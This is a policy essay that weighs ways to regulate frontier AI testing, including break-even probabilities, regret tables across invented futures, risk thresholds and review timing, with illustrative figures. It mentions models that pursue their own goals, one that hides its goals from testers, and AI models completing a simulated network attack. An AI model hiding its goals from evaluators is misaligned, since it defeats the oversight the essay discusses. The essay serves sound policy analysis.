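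*Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper by Gibson and Tang (2025), argues that standard cost-benefit analysis (CBA) is hard to apply to AI rules because the costs and benefits are very uncertain and the harm could be nearly existential. It suggests break-even analysis, some precaution, and treating a rule as something the government can later expand, revise or abandon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also describes CBA as poorly suited to such decisions, and adds that alternatives such as robust decision making (RDM) remain largely untested for frontier AI. The example below uses invented figures to explore how much these tools can help a decision-maker.

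### The options and their costs

Under voluntary testing, developers decide whether to submit a model, as they do now. Under a mandate without a veto, the government tests every covered model for up to 30 days, and the developer may then release it whatever the result. Under a mandate with a veto, the government can also block a model's release. The Committee for Justice, an advocacy group, argues that a veto turns testing into licensing. That is a good reason to treat the veto as a separate option.

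Suppose voluntary testing prevents 30% of harmful releases, and a mandate without a veto prevents 40% because it reaches models that developers would have kept from the testers. Adding a veto to the mandate raises this to 60%, because developers can no longer ignore the findings.

The mandate also delays each model's release. A 30-day delay cost $100 million in the earlier example, but testers can do half of their work while the developer prepares the release, so the delay here costs $50 million. If testers can veto a release, they wrongly block 10% of harmless models for 90 days, at a cost of $300 million each. This adds an average of $30 million per model. The cost of running the tests is negligible.

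### Break-even probabilities

Let p be the probability that releasing a given model would do $100 billion of harm. The table gives the break-even value of p for each pair of options, calculated as in the earlier example.

| Change | Extra cost per model | Extra share of harmful releases prevented | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| From voluntary testing to a mandate without a veto | $50 million | 10 points | 0.50% |
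| From a mandate without a veto to one with a veto | $30 million | 20 points | 0.15% |
| From voluntary testing to a mandate with a veto | $80 million | 30 points | 0.27% |

Voluntary testing is therefore best if p is below about 0.27%, and a mandate with a veto is best if p is higher. A mandate without a veto is not best at any value of p, but that conclusion depends on how long mistaken blocks last. If they lasted for years and cost $3 billion each, a mandate without a veto would be best whenever p was between 0.5% and 1.5%.

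Gibson and Tang advise policymakers to err on the side of caution. To follow this advice, Congress would have to choose a margin. A factor of 3, like the ones British inspectors use to judge gross disproportion, would lower the threshold for the veto from 0.27% to 0.09%. The calculation can't justify that factor, so choosing it is a judgement about how cautious to be.

### Effects that the dollars leave out

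In *Deciding how to decide* (2020), Sharpe, Mercure and colleagues argue that CBA works only under three conditions. The policy must leave the structure of the economy largely unchanged, differences between the people affected must not matter much to the choice, and analysts must be able to assign probabilities to the outcomes. They propose "risk-opportunity analysis" for other cases and regard CBA as the special case in which the conditions hold.

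In a risk-opportunity analysis, the analyst maps a policy's effects over time, including those that reinforce themselves. The analyst then reports the best, worst and most likely outcomes in their own units, such as deaths, jobs or dollars, without adding them up. A decision-maker weighs these outcomes and publishes the reasons for the decision.

Sharpe and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 2014 cost-benefit study of replacements for coal power, which ranked gas first and solar last. The study compared costs at one moment. But the cost of solar power has fallen by 28% with each doubling of worldwide capacity, while gas shows no such trend. Three more doublings would reduce solar's cost to about 37% of its starting level. Sharpe and colleagues think their method might have ranked solar first even on the cost of electricity alone.

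An analyst applying this approach to a testing mandate would pay attention to what testers learn. If two years of compulsory tests gave them enough experience to prevent 50% of harmful releases instead of 40%, the break-even probability for a mandate without a veto would fall from 0.5% to 0.25%. The analyst would also report separately how each option affects small developers and the security of companies' secrets.

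Congress would learn more about the options this way but would not get a ranking of them, because Sharpe and colleagues leave the final weighing to qualitative judgement. They also acknowledge that finance ministries may fear a bias towards action if officials can escape CBA by calling their policies transformational.

### How well founded are the risk estimates?

Congress still needs to know whether p is above 0.27%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who estimated the chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They put the chance above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks.

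A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, well above the threshold. But the experts estimated the risk from AI as a whole. If five new models a year contribute equally to one of these risks, each adds about 0.4 percentage points and the veto passes the test, but with fifty models each adds 0.04 points and it fails. Some of the risks, such as the centralization of power, are also hard to find by testing a model.

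The evidence is better for some dangers than for others. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) looked for minimum standards that could apply to all developers. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year (90% range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They also had results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. No model released before April 2026 had completed the attack. GPT-5.5, released that month, completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10.

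Anterola and colleagues calculated that restrictions on access to such a model would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure to keep its added expected harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that unrestricted public access would add roughly $67 billion a year, or about $13 billion if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. However, the other inputs are their own illustrative assumptions, and they consider the evidence weakest on how well restrictions work. When they applied the same method to biological attacks, there was too little evidence to support a number.

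An analyst could grade the estimates as follows.

| Risk | Best evidence | Largest gap | Strength of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Crime losses and simulated attacks | How well safeguards keep attackers out | Moderate |
| Biological attacks | Tests of what a model can help people do | How many people would try, and with what success | Weak |
| A model pursuing its own goals | Behaviour in tests | No past cases of large-scale harm | Very weak |

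These grades don't show whether p is above 0.27%. They do suggest that a veto against cyberattacks is better used to limit who gets access to a model than to forbid its release. They also show that a legislator who supports the veto because of biological attacks is acting on weak knowledge. That may be reasonable, but the legislator should acknowledge that the knowledge is weak.

### Five possible futures

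*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes using RDM to improve developers' safety policies. The proposal is conceptual and includes no simulation, but the three options are simple enough for a small trial. The table gives the expected cost per model, including the harm that testing fails to prevent. Low risk means p is 0.01%, and high risk means p is 1%.

| Future | Voluntary testing | Mandate without a veto | Mandate with a veto |
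|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, short blocks | $7 million | $56 million | $84 million |
| Low risk, long blocks | $7 million | $56 million | $354 million |
| High risk, short blocks | $700 million | $650 million | $480 million |
| High risk, long blocks | $700 million | $650 million | $747 million |
| High risk, short blocks, developers stop volunteering | $1 billion | $650 million | $480 million |

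No option is best in every future. The largest regret is $520 million for voluntary testing, $170 million for a mandate without a veto and $347 million for a mandate with one, so the mandate without a veto is the minimax-regret choice. But Congress can rule out the two futures with long blocks by writing a 90-day limit into the statute. The largest regret for the mandate with a veto then falls to $77 million, which makes it the minimax-regret choice instead.

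This is the most useful result of the exercise because Congress controls the length of a block. The result assumes that a developer can fix a dangerous model within 90 days. If developers can't, the model is released anyway when the block ends, and a mandate with a veto may prevent little more harm than one without.

Five invented futures are a very small sample. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) describes a fuller analysis. The researchers built 100 versions of a climate-economy model from published work, used them to derive candidate policies, and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. An analyst of AI risk would have far fewer published models to draw on.

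Mengesha's own concern is what happens when prevention fails, as it does for 40% of harmful releases even with the veto. He proposes a public registry of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan in it stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Companies could also post bonds they would lose if they failed to act.

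If such plans halved the damage from harmful releases, the veto's advantage over voluntary testing in the high-risk future with short blocks would shrink from $220 million to $70 million per model. But Mengesha warns that organisations might file plans they can't carry out, and that filed plans could create false confidence.

### A limit that no benefit can override

Some legislators may want to forbid any release above a certain risk, however large its benefits. US aviation has such a limit, under which a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

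In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain how a regulator could set a risk threshold for AI. The regulator chooses a tolerable level of risk, models the ways a system could cause harm, and works out which capabilities would push the risk above that level unless the developer adds safeguards. Decisions then depend mainly on those capabilities, which testers can measure more reliably than the risk itself.

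Suppose Congress sets the limit at a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that one model enables a catastrophic attack. Analysts expect five hostile groups a year to try to use the model, and give any group that gets past the safeguards a 1% chance of success. The safeguards must then stop all but 1 group in 500, because

5 × 0.01 × 1/500 = 1/10,000.

Testers can examine the safeguards, but the figures of five groups and 1% are guesses. If fifty groups tried instead of five, the safeguards would have to stop all but 1 in 5,000 attempts.

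For this reason, Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should currently inform decisions without determining them. A developer whose model crosses a threshold might have to notify the regulator, run further tests or ask for permission. In the worked example, this would replace a simple veto with a series of steps, the last of which is a block.

Congress would also have to say what the limit covers. US rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A separate limit for each AI model would let small risks add up, as with the ten plants that each fell below a regulator's threshold. Ziosi and colleagues similarly warn that developers who compare each model only with its predecessor or a rival may not notice the total risk rising.

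In practice, few people have stated such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because its policy used undefined terms such as "severe harm". *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and argues that engineers can't set them on the public's behalf. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds.

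A strict limit needs somebody with the power to enforce it, so if Congress adopts one, it has already rejected voluntary testing and a mandate without a veto, regardless of the break-even table. The limit therefore settles the choice more firmly than any of the calculations, but adopting it depends on a value judgement.

### Who decides, and when do they look again?

Congress should set the limit and the maximum length of a block, since both involve trading some people's safety against other people's benefits. Government testers would report what a model can do, and a separate official or judge would decide whether to block it, much as the NRC's commissioners voted on their staff's analysis.

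It is less clear when Congress should act. AEI's *The Value of Waiting* applies the option value of waiting to regulators and presents it as a reason not to pass AI bills yet. Gibson and Tang use the same theory to argue for rules that the government can easily change. Kolt and colleagues add that the case for acting can weaken with time, as when a lockdown starts after a disease has spread.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) suggests that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate later. Suppose that training and equipping testers takes a year and costs $50 million, and that developers release ten covered models a year. In the high-risk future with short blocks, the veto saves $220 million per model compared with voluntary testing, so a government starting from nothing loses $2.2 billion during the year it spends preparing. Preparing now is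 worthwhile if the chance of that future is above about 2.3%. Someone who opposes a mandate today could accept this argument, though the money is wasted if the government never uses the testers.

### Does the framework just dress up a political choice?

Critics could fairly call every weight in this example arbitrary, since including the two futures with long blocks changed which option had the smallest regret. An official who wanted a particular answer could choose futures that produce it.

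However, an ordinary CBA also contains such choices. Sharpe and colleagues point out that analysts can convert health or the environment into money in several ways, and that the method they choose determines how much each counts. In the worked example, critics can replace any figure they dislike. If they think the veto would prevent only 45% of harmful releases, the probability at which it beats voluntary testing rises from 0.27% to about 0.53%. They would then know that they disagree with its supporters about how well a veto works, which people can investigate.

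How much risk to tolerate is and should remain a political decision, but Congress can make manipulation harder by setting the risk limit and choosing which futures to analyze before it sees the results.

### Does AI change faster than any review cycle?

In February 2026, the best models failed every attempt at the simulated network attack, but by April one model succeeded in most of its attempts. A federal rule can spend about 240 days in review and public comment, longer than that change took. Anterola and colleagues also had to reject the hacking benchmark Cybench as a measure because the best models now solve about 93% of its puzzles, up from 55% in October 2025. A rule that specified a Cybench score would have become useless within a year.

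Congress can deal with part of this problem by putting the slow-changing decisions in the statute and leaving the tests to the agency. For example, the statute could limit the probability of a catastrophe, and that limit wouldn't go out of date when a benchmark does. A review could also start after a specified event, such as a model completing an attack that no earlier model could, instead of on a fixed date. Kolt and colleagues found that existing frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, have ways to change their rules but don't specify what information would lead to a change. The researchers don't think this is necessarily a defect, because nobody can anticipate every contingency.

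The objection still applies to dangers that nobody measures, because no test result would trigger a review. Congress could also require a yearly review of these dangers, but a year is a long time at this pace.

### Does counting the costs precisely bias the result?

Analysts can usually quantify the paperwork a rule creates more easily than the harm it prevents. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* modelled how AI rules would affect businesses' costs, customers' trust and investment, and discussed harm prevention separately. Its annexes note that a study supporting the EU's AI Act calculated only compliance costs. Readers can then assume the uncalculated benefits are zero, as they could with EPA's gas turbine rule.

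The best remedy is to treat costs and benefits the same way, since many of the costs are vague too. *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine, 2025) examines what society gives up when rules discourage innovation, a loss nobody can observe directly. In the earlier break-even example, plausible costs of delay ranged from $10 million to $800 million. Reporting that whole range beside the break-even probability avoids making the costs look better known than they are.

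This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because a company can present its accounts at a hearing, while the people a rule would save don't know who they are. Congress could compensate by requiring the agency to explain decisions not to test as well as decisions to test.

### Can a speculative worst case justify anything?

The opposite worry is that people will be persuaded by any scenario that is terrible enough. In *Rules for Robots*, the economist Broughel warns against "Pascal's mugging", named after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens an enormous harm. The threat is almost certainly empty, but someone who relies on expected values may still pay because the harm is so large.

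The break-even calculation has the same weakness. At $10 million per life, the death of everyone on Earth is a loss of about $80 quadrillion. A mandate with a veto would be worth its cost if the chance of extinction from one release exceeded 1 in 300 million. If a complete ban on new models cost $1 trillion and removed the danger, it would break even at a probability of about 1 in 80,000. Nobody can show that the true probability is below either figure.

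But blocking a model has its own worst case, such as a deadly plague that the model would have prevented, as in Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle. If neither scenario has evidence behind it, neither should decide the matter, so Farber's proposal to exclude "pure conjecture" is sensible here. Kaivanto (2025) argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that weak versions of the two principles are compatible.

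Congress could make the government's powers depend on the evidence. A credible path to catastrophe would be enough to require a short test, but the government could block a release only if testers had shown that the model could carry out a crucial step. This would prevent the government from blocking releases because of unsupported fears. It would also give the government little power over dangers that testers can't yet detect, such as a model that hides its goals, and people who consider those the worst dangers would have good reason to object.
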